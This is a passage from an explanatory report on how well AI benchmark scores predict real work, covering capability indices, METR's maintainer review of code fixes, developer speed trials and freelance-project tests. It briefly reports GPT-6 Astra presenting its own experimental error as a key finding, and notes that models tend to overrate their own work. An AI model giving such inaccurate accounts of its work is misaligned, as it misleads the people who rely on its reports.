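SWE-bench Verified predicted time horizons worse than guessing the average for every model would, even though it also tests programming. But benchmarks were included if they had at least five models in common with METR's data, and with so few models a very high or very low R² can easily occur by chance. FrontierMath's R² of 0.97 came from only about ten models.

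Combining many benchmarks into one capability value raised the R² to 0.85.

### One scale for models and tests

You can't assume a model will get the same percentage on two tests, because tests differ in difficulty. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning effort scored 78% on a mock version of an American school mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath.

To deal with this, Ho and colleagues give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is then

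expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. As capability rises, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve, climbing slowly near 0% and 100% and quickly in between. The curve is steep when the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, because a small increase in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them. This method is close to item response theory, but it uses whole-test scores instead of answers to single questions.

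The method works like this:

1. Collect the known scores. The paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the possible pairs.
2. Set every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1, and calculate the score that the formula gives for each pair.
3. Adjust all the values together until the squared gaps between calculated and actual scores are as small as possible, with a small penalty for extreme values.
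4. Hold one benchmark fixed. Otherwise, adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would fit the data equally well.

The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. It doesn't use release dates, but its estimates of the best models' capability still rise fairly steadily, by about 0.55 units a year.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for a later version of the system, which uses a different scale, gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI is an early test in the series that includes ARC-AGI-3.

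| Model's capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

To guess one score from the other, we can work backwards through the curve. Suppose a model scores 72% on ARC-AGI. Its capability is then about

145.4 + ln(0.72 / 0.28) / 0.21 ≈ 149.9

and a model at that level should get about 59% on WeirdML.

Predicting a model's ARC-AGI score from its WeirdML score is less precise than the reverse. If its WeirdML score could be anywhere from 54% to 64%, its expected ARC-AGI score could be anywhere from 60% to 82%. A small error on a test where scores rise slowly with capability becomes a large one on a test where they rise quickly. Scores near 0% or 100% are also poor predictors, because models with a wide range of capabilities get nearly the same score.

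### How far off the predictions are

The paper's average squared error is 0.0098, so a typical prediction misses by √0.0098 ≈ 0.10, or 10 percentage points. This number comes from a table that covers both the fit and a cross-validation, which hides a tenth of the scores at a time and predicts them from the rest. The 10-point error is probably for the hidden scores, because another statistic in the table implies an error of only about 7 points on the scores used in the fit.

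An error of 10 points is far smaller than the roughly 27 points someone would get by guessing the overall average for every model and test. But it is large compared with the gaps between leading models, which are often two or three points. The method also used more information than most readers have. The models had about seven scores each, and the curve for each test used scores from every model that had taken it, including later ones.

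Some of the errors follow a pattern by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic focuses more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. They also cite Greg Burnham's finding that two numbers per model explain most of the variation in scores. One roughly measures general capability. The other, which Burnham calls "Claudiness", measures strength in coding combined with weakness in vision and mathematics.

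Ho and colleagues also tested whether models score higher on the benchmarks their developers advertise. They estimated each model's capability once from nine recent benchmarks that leading developers had reported and once from ten that no leading developer had reported. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks, which is two or three months of progress at the usual rate. Splitting the benchmarks at random often produced a gap that large (p = 0.22 on average). So a typical advertised score does not seem badly inflated relative to other tests, though a few could be.

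The method also probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet, and that would make its predictions for better models too low. Its results also depend on how people group questions into benchmarks. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, those questions would count about twice as much.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this approach to a growing collection of results. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and gives a total of 264 models. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A score of 160 means nothing by itself, but a ten-point gap should represent about the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

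Epoch adjusts the scores before using them. It rescales multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero, and it allows for known faults in the questions. In the first version of FrontierMath, for example, 43% of the problems in the three easier tiers had errors. Epoch then takes each model's best score on each benchmark across all tested settings. This is meant to show the model's best performance, but it also favours lucky results.

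The latest values of Epoch's index are from autumn 2026. After GPT-6 Astra's release in September, Lee ranked it first with 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November gave the new Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 and GPT-6 Astra 169. GPT-6 Astra's value had risen three points in two months, presumably because Epoch recalculates the whole index when new results arrive. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then put GPT-6.2 Astra alongside Fable 5.2 at the top.

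Based on the slopes, a two-point lead on the index adds at most about 10 percentage points to a model's expected score on ARC-AGI and 4 on WeirdML. It adds much less when both models are already near the top of a test.

A two-point lead is also small compared with the uncertainty. An earlier set of values from Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5 at 161 (range 158 to 169) and Claude Opus 4.7 at 156 (range 153 to 164), so the ranges overlap a lot even with a five-point gap. But some of the uncertainty may affect both models in the same way, so their order could be more certain than the overlap suggests.

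Epoch also calculates separate values for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra's mathematics value was 170, which means it did as well on mathematics tests as we'd expect from a model with an overall value of 170. Its software engineering value was 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The overall ranking would therefore have slightly misled someone choosing a model for programming.

### Rating what each question demands

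A capability value predicts a model's average score on a test, but users often want to know whether the model can do one particular task. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8% on AIME, a school mathematics exam, but that average doesn't show which problems it would solve, even if we know that one is easy and another is hard.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* proposes rating the demands of every question on 18 scales, most from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding what other people believe, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it takes, because both can make a question harder without requiring any new ability. For example, ten simple sums marked all or nothing need no more mathematical skill than one sum, but a model that gets each sum right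 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

The researchers had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks using written descriptions of each level, which produced nearly 290,000 ratings. They then ran 15 AI models on the questions and worked out an ability profile for each, which shows how high a demand the model could handle on each scale. In a simplified example with four scales, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question requires more of the second ability than the model has.

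For each model, the researchers trained a small program that uses a question's ratings to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly. These programs predicted success better than programs that used the question's text, and their advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks not used in training. The ratings are therefore more promising than the text for predicting performance on unfamiliar work, but the predictions may still be too unreliable to act on.

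The profiles also suggest that a single capability value can mislead, because two models with similar averages could fail at different things. Larger models mostly had more knowledge, while models trained to reason at length were better at logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, social understanding.

Unlike an ECI value, a profile also doesn't depend on which other models are in the data. But making one means running the model on thousands of rated questions (though a smaller set also gave consistent results), so a reader can't get one from a headline score alone. The study's models are from the generation of OpenAI's o1, and newer ones may have different strengths.

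### A test on which the strongest models did badly

*TASTE*, a test from August 2026 by Baig, Joren and Benton, looks like a clear case of general capability failing to predict a specific skill. It measures how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, the model has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic explains that the team looked for cases where people agreed, because otherwise it would be unclear which answer was right.

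The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts and 50% for tossing a coin. In November, Sarah Wang reported a rerun with three newer models. Two scored near 50%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below that, despite being at or near the top of the general rankings.

A test of 92 pairs is too small to show that newer models had become worse at judging research. If a model is only guessing, its score on a test this short has a standard error of about 5 points, so 95% of the time it would score between about 40% and 60%. The August result is at the edge of that range, and it was the best of several. If five models had all been guessing independently, the chance that at least one would reach 60% is about 18%. The standard error of the difference between a model at 60% and one at 50% is about 7 points, so the apparent decline could also be chance.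 Different prompts or settings in the rerun might have mattered too.

The gap between models and experts is better supported. The best model scored 17 points below the human estimate, more than three times the standard error of the model's score, although the human estimate is also uncertain. So models that were strong on other tests still lacked the judgement of an experienced researcher, or at least didn't share the same preferences. TASTE can't distinguish poor judgement from different preferences, because it compares a model's choices with what researchers liked, not with how the research turned out.

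### Two rankings of the same models

Two indices built from sound scores can also give different results. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) gives Fable 5.2's score as 65, and Astra's works out to 62.

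The two indices had disagreed more in September, when Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) placed the model well behind Fable 5.1 and level with its own predecessor.

| Month and model | Artificial Analysis | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| September: Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 164 |
| September: GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 166 |
| September: GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 162 |
| November: Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 174 |
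| November: GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | About level with Fable 5.2 |

In September the indices disagreed about which model was best. By November they agreed on the top two models and disagreed only about whether there was a real gap between them. A third ranking from the same month reversed the order of those two. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although they rated it poor at software engineering.

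Much of the disagreement probably comes from which tests each index includes and how much each one counts. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category for factual knowledge and reasoning. It has no category for mathematics, and 60% of the index uses private questions or answers. Epoch's weights come from its statistical fit, and its list includes several mathematics tests and many old public ones. GPT-6 Astra was strongest at mathematics, so an index with more mathematics would tend to favour that model.

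A single test can decide the order of the top models on an index. The office-work test AA-Briefcase makes up 15% of Artificial Analysis' index, so a model that scored 20 points higher than another on that test would gain three index points on it, which is as large as Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra.

Changing the tests also changes the scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond in September because it was saturated, and made larger changes in October. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 61 to 57 over those weeks, although the model hadn't changed. Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November and Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the older version, so these scores don't show that Fable 5.2 is slightly worse.

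A model's overall score can also rise while its score in one area falls. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the Intelligence Index but three points lower on Artificial Analysis' separate coding index, mainly because it dropped 14 points on one test, where it left key facts out of its answers more often. Neither overall ranking takes speed into account. Fable 5.2, the top-ranked model, took an average of 45 minutes per task to score 65, as O'Shei points out, so it could be a bad choice for anyone who needs a quick answer.

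### Regression toward the mean

A model that stands out on one test will usually stand out less on the next. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean, and it happens even if nobody has cheated and the model hasn't changed.

We can think of a score as having two parts, one from general capability and one specific to this model on this test. The specific part includes special strengths, training on similar material, a scaffold that suits the model, and luck. A model with an outstanding score probably did well on both parts. On a different test, its general capability still helps, but the specific part could help or hurt and will be about zero on average.

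If the two tests have the same spread of scores, and the specific parts are unrelated, then

expected lead on the next test = r × lead on this test

where "lead" means the distance above the average of some group of models, and r is the correlation between the two tests in that group:

r = capability variance / (capability variance + test-specific variance)

Scores on the same kind of test can correlate strongly in one group of models and weakly in another. The numbers below are invented, though the test-specific spread of 10 points is similar to the typical prediction error in Ho and colleagues' data.

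| Group | Spread in capability | Test-specific spread | r | Expected lead after a 10-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models from several years | 20 points | 10 points | 0.8 | 8 points |
| This month's leading models | 5 points | 10 points | 0.2 | 2 points |

The leading models all have high general capability, so most of the difference between their scores on any one test comes from factors specific to that test. Benchmarks can therefore correlate strongly overall and still be a poor guide to which of two leading models will score higher on the next test. A gap between 90% and 40% on one test is good evidence that the higher-scoring model will also do better on a different test, but a gap between 90% and 87% is weak evidence.

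GPT-6 Astra's values from September fit the pattern. It had a record 170 in mathematics, but 166 on the index as a whole and 164 in software engineering, so anyone who expected its mathematics value everywhere would have guessed too high. Launch posts encourage this mistake when they lead with a model's best results. Regression also works in the other direction, so a model with one surprisingly bad score will usually look better on the next test.

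The right average to adjust a score towards depends on what else the reader knows about the model. If a new flagship from a leading developer has an outstanding score, a good guess lies between that score and the average for other recent flagships. Adjusting towards the average of every model since 2023 would make the guess far too low.

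## How well do scores predict performance in real work?

AI models usually complete less real work than their benchmark scores suggest, at least when nobody helps them. The gap depends on the work. On one test of professional tasks, the best model of 2026 scores about 75%, while on a test made of freelance projects, the highest published rate is about 16%. Sometimes a test also makes a model look less useful than it is.

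### Code that passes the tests but fails review

In an open-source software project, maintainers read proposed code changes and either merge them into the project or ask for corrections. SWE-bench Verified uses automatic checks instead. In March 2026, METR published a study of how much difference that makes.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects: the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for the benchmark's bug reports. Of these changes, 265 had passed the automatic checks. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them which changes came from AI.

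The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human fixes, even though their projects had accepted all of them. Reviewers evidently disagree a good deal, so METR divides each model's merge rate by 68%. If the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 50%.

Merge rates were 34.9 points below the test scores before this adjustment and 24.2 points below after it, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The two gaps together imply these averages for the five models:

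| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Passed the automatic checks | about 58% |
| Maintainers would merge | about 23% |
| Maintainers would merge, adjusted | about 33% |

METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the checks, even after allowing for noise in their decisions. On these averages, the share is a little over 40%. The adjustment for noise is uncertain because it relies on a human rate measured on 47 fixes, which has a standard error of about 7 points. If the true human rate were 61% or 75%, the adjusted gap would be about 20 or 27 points. The gap is real, but its size is less certain than METR's error bars suggest, because they leave out this source of error.

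The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the change didn't properly fix the bug, it fixed the bug but broke other code, or it worked but was badly written, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more checks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found that more of its passing changes didn't do what the report asked. Many changes that would have failed the checks with earlier models failed only on quality with Claude 4 Opus, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved the quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the recent Claude models.

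The reason for a rejection matters to a user because a badly written fix may need only a few minutes of tidying, while a change that passes the checks without fixing the bug can do harm if nobody notices. But most of the rejected changes were not close to acceptable. Even when METR counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models' adjusted scores were only about half of their test scores.

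The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the difference may come from how strict those two reviewers are. Either way, someone who subtracts 24 points from a model's score to predict its results on their own project could easily be 20 points off.

METR doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise. METR thinks better instructions could probably fix many of the quality problems too. The set-up also differed from normal reviewing in some ways that hurt the models and some that helped them. The maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic tests while reviewing, but METR asked them not to penalise a change for lacking new tests, which a human contributor would have to write.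 METR assumed that changes which failed the checks would also fail review, although some were probably fine because the benchmark has faulty tests. The models came out between mid-2024 and September 2025, so the study doesn't show how a 2026 model would do.

### When a user's task mix differs from the benchmark's

Maintainers judge the same tasks by a different standard from the automatic checks. A score can also mislead when the standard is the same but the tasks differ. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) presents an economic model of this second problem. "Jagged" refers to AI's uneven performance across tasks. A benchmark averages over one mix of tasks and every organisation has its own mix, so a system that looks reliable on average can fail at the tasks a particular organisation does most. The paper's main result is that losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly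 when the tasks an organisation does most are those the system handles worst.

Suppose a model succeeds at 95% of document summaries and 60% of spreadsheet reconciliations, and a benchmark contains equal numbers of both. Its score is

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%

An accountant who spends four fifths of the time on spreadsheets will see

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%

while a researcher with the opposite mix will see

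0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%

Both users are about 10 points away from the score, in opposite directions, and nobody has exaggerated anything.

With any number of task types, we can write

user's error rate − benchmark's error rate = Σ (uₖ − bₖ) × eₖ

where uₖ is the share of task type *k* in the user's work, bₖ is its share in the benchmark, and eₖ is how often the model fails at it. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so if a user does more of one type than the benchmark contains, they must do less of another. The result is positive when the model fails more often at what the user does more of. With only two types, it is the difference in the mix times the difference in success rates. For the accountant that is 0.3 × 35 = 10.5 points. If the model were equally good at both tasks, the mix wouldn't matter at all.

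A difference in mix can also change which model is the better choice. Suppose a rival succeeds at 75% of both tasks:

| User | Uneven model | Steady model |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, even mix | 77.5% | 75% |
| Accountant, four fifths spreadsheets | 67% | 75% |
| Researcher, four fifths summaries | 88% | 75% |

The accountant should choose the model with the lower score. The same arithmetic applies to improvements, so raising the uneven model's success on spreadsheets from 60% to 70% would add 5 points to its benchmark score but 8 points to its success rate on the accountant's work. Gans argues that organisations that know their own workflow will therefore invest in targeted fixes that look less valuable on a public benchmark.

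Gans recommends that developers publish results by task category so that organisations can reweight them, which would help the accountant. Similar breakdowns already exist for a few broad fields. Lee, for example, gives separate values for mathematics and software engineering.

But reweighting only works for kinds of task that the benchmark contains. Nearly nine in ten SWE-bench Verified tasks are bug fixes, so a programmer who mostly designs new features has little to reweight. Reweighting also assumes that "success" means the same thing on the test as at work, which METR's maintainers showed isn't always true. And the mix of tasks at work depends on the model, because people tend to give a model the tasks they expect it to do well. The theory explains how the error arises and which direction it takes, but estimating its size for a typical organisation requires data.

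### Predicted, felt and measured speed

Many people want to know whether a model will save them time, not just how many tasks it can finish alone. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether the developers could use AI on each task, so that the two groups would be about equally hard on average.

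The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards, they still believed AI had made them 20% faster, a 39-point gap in perception according to Dubach (2026).

The best models at that time could solve roughly 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks by themselves, so it may seem strange that they slowed anyone down. METR says the results from its maintainers make this slightly less surprising. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to fix a bug alone. Using AI means spending 25 minutes on instructions, waiting and checking, and then starting from scratch if the result is unusable. If a share *p* of results is usable, the average time is

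25 + 60 × (1 − p) minutes

If *p* is 50%, roughly the test score, the expected time is 55 minutes, and using AI saves a little time. If only 25% of the results are good enough to merge, the expected time is 70 minutes, and using AI takes longer than working without it. The break-even point is about 42%. These times are invented, and in practice an unusable result often contains something worth keeping. But the example shows that someone who moderately overestimates *p* can expect AI to save time when it will actually add time.

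Speeding up one part of a job also has a limited effect on the whole. Dubach estimates that writing code makes up 25% to 35% of software development. If that is right, a tool that halves the time spent writing code saves only about 13% to 18% of total development time, unless it also helps with other tasks such as planning and reviewing.

METR (2026) reports a larger follow-up that began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones, and they submitted more than 800 tasks. The results of both trials are:

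| | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, predicted | −24% | |
| Early 2025, felt afterwards | −20% | |
| Early 2025, measured | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative number means tasks took less time. Both measured results from the follow-up suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. The slowdown in the original trial was only just distinguishable from zero, and it came from a small group of experts working on familiar code, so it was not good evidence that AI slows programmers in general.

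METR thinks the follow-up probably understates the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

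For example, suppose AI halves the time on 40 of every 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 60. The true time saving is 20%. If developers keep 20 of the 40 tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, only 20 of the remaining 80 tasks benefit, and the measured saving is 12.5%.

Other problems are harder to assess. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so it is unclear how long their tasks took. Some were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the change and is redesigning the study.

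People who try a model at work for a few weeks to check its scores can still misjudge how much it helps. The developers in the original trial had used AI this way, and they were wrong about whether it had made them faster. Timing a few tasks with AI and a few without it would tell someone more than their general impression.

### Tests built from paid work

Some newer benchmarks use tasks from paid work to make the test more like the job. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in nine sectors of the economy. Most are jobs that people do largely on a computer, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. In one task, the model acts as a police firearms instructor and writes a formal report for the chief about buying new rifles. In the 2025 results, judges usually preferred software development work by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to work by humans, but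 no model beat people at every kind of task.

GDPval is closer to office work than a multiple-choice test is, but someone still has to turn the job into a clear written assignment. Both models are also more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on whole projects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs collected 240 of them from freelancers on the website Upwork, in 23 fields that include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the projects were worth over $144,000 in total, or about $600 each. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

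The highest rate in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* is 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. In one project, a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than the ones earlier AI models made, but on closer inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude. In another, the client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, along with a malformed 3D model that had no surface textures.

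Someone has to open the 3D file to notice that, which makes these projects hard to grade automatically. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and set its threshold so that it matched the human evaluators on four earlier systems. It then tried the judge on newer models:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier systems, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
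| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The match on the earlier systems was built in, so only the lower two rows test the judge. It overrated both models by a factor of two to three. But it ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators did (rank correlation of 0.90). The overrating resembles METR's result for code, where automatic checks also gave much higher numbers than human reviewers. In both cases, the automatic score was a poor guide to how much of the work a client or maintainer would accept.

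Other tests of professional work give very different numbers. APEX-Agents tests models on investment banking, corporate law and consulting tasks that take people several hours. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 75.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 68.6%, each with a margin of error of about 5 points. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports a best score of 12% on difficult tasks from fields such as chip design, quantitative trading and biology.

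Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are closely related models, so the difference between 15.8% on freelance projects and 68.6% on APEX-Agents must come mostly from the tests. Bankers and lawyers work largely with documents and spreadsheets, while many of the freelance projects need specialised software for 3D design, video or sound. The tests also define success differently. A lawyer would probably underestimate AI's usefulness in legal work if they went by the freelance rate, and the APEX score would lead an animator to greatly overestimate its usefulness in animation.

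Researchers also disagree about which fields to test. GDPval chooses fields by their share of the economy. Kan and colleagues call this a mistake, because they expect the most advanced models to be used mainly where the work is valuable enough to justify the cost. Their benchmark, GDPx, deliberately leaves out government and real estate. That is sensible for tracking the best models, but it makes GDPx a poor guide for an estate agent, who would learn more from GDPval.

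### Testing models on Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested models more directly by giving them the work its own employees do. In November 2026, Hong tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models this way. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index.

In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round, which had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

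In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the items on Epoch's marking scheme. Hong, Burnham and Bye still count every task as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back if a person had submitted it.

These two statements are compatible because a piece of work, like a set of sums marked all or nothing, has to meet every requirement at once. If a task has ten requirements and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one, its chance of meeting all ten is:

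| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

This is only an illustration, because real requirements vary in difficulty and aren't independent. But it shows that a model can score 65% and finish almost no tasks, and that the share it finishes can grow very quickly once its score passes 90%. It would be badly wrong to assume that a model scoring 65% could take over 65% of the tasks, and it could also be wrong to expect slow progress from here.

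The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required judgement, though open-weight models had trouble even with the clearly defined ones. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on text length too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader who checked only that the experiment ran and the report had findings would have missed the mistake. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style, but it put so much into a chart that readers would struggle to understand it.

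Eleven tasks from one research organisation can't represent office work in general. Epoch set both the tasks and the standard, which may be stricter than that of many workplaces. The method is still useful because other organisations can copy it. A law firm that gave a model ten recent assignments and marked the results as it would a junior lawyer's would learn more about how well the model does the firm's work than it would from Epoch's results.

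### When a test makes a model look worse than it is

Most of these tests require a model to finish the work alone, in one attempt. People rarely use AI that way. They comment on a draft and ask for another, or correct the last few mistakes themselves. If 40% of first drafts are acceptable and one round of comments makes half of the others acceptable, 70% end up acceptable. In METR's study, that model's success rate would be 40%. But reaching 70% takes up the time of whoever writes the comments.

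Evaluators can also give a model too few tools or too little time. To avoid this in its latest round, the Center for AI Safety ran each model in its developer's own coding agent, where it could click and type in more than 30 professional programs. Each model had up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics processor when it needed one. A separate AI critic reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the model kept revising until the critic approved it or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety says the critic improved results because models tend to overrate their own work.

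A user with an ordinary subscription may have none of this, so the 15.8% success rate could be too high for them, and it could be too low for a company that adds human feedback. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project. If it had spent the full budget every time, each success would have cost about $950 (150 / 0.158), compared with an average price of about $600 for the human version. The true cost was lower because it didn't always reach the limit, but a buyer would also have to pay someone to identify the roughly one in six projects that were good enough.

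Scores often leave out speed as well. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. For someone waiting for the result, the gain in speed may matter more than the higher score.

### Which gaps have narrowed in 2026

The clearest improvement is on the freelance projects. When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, the best system completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard. By July 2026 the best rate was more than six times as high. Some of that rise came from the better tools and the critic. The models must also have improved, because Fable 5 did nearly twice as well as Opus 4.8 in the same kind of set-up, though with three times the budget to cover its higher prices. Fable 5 still failed on more than four fifths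 of the projects. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are newer and may do better.

Epoch's experience also suggests progress, though at a lower level than its benchmark rankings might lead people to expect. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand real tasks from his own job to AI agents, which failed all of them. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Hong and colleagues therefore removed the chart task from the test. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out what AI still can't do, but removing tasks once models can do them will make the average score understate progress.

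AI tools probably now speed programmers up, after slowing them down in METR's original trial in early 2025. METR believes this mainly because of developers' own reports, which were badly wrong in that trial. Developers' refusal to work without AI is somewhat better evidence, since they gave up paid work, but it shows how much they value the tools, not how much time they save.

Simple mistakes have become less of a problem too. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who used the model before its release, writes that its weaknesses are no longer mainly basic errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. Mollick still finds it much worse than people at important parts of many tasks. This is one experienced user's impression, but it fits Epoch's finding that the remaining failures are mostly in judgement and open-ended work. Users may find such failures harder to notice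 than an arithmetic error.

Nobody has shown that the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers has narrowed. In METR's data, the models' test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than their merge rates, which suggests the gap was growing. But this estimate has a standard error of 5.5 points, and it falls to 4.1 with a standard error of 12.1 when METR includes only the models that were the best at their release. The data end with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Models have since gone from solving about three quarters of SWE-bench Verified to nearly all of it, and it is unknown how many of those extra fixes a maintainer would merge.

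## How accurate have forecasts of AI scores been?

People sometimes have to guess how future models will score, for example when deciding whether to buy a tool now or wait a year. Since 2021, several groups have recorded such guesses before the results came in. Most were too low, some by a wide margin. People who follow AI closely did fairly well when forecasting only one year ahead.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

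In December 2024, AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, began asking people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The 421 respondents were not typical of the public. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, according to Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results. Of the respondents, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

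They predicted the best score that any AI would reach on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs | 55.0%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
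| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2.0%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

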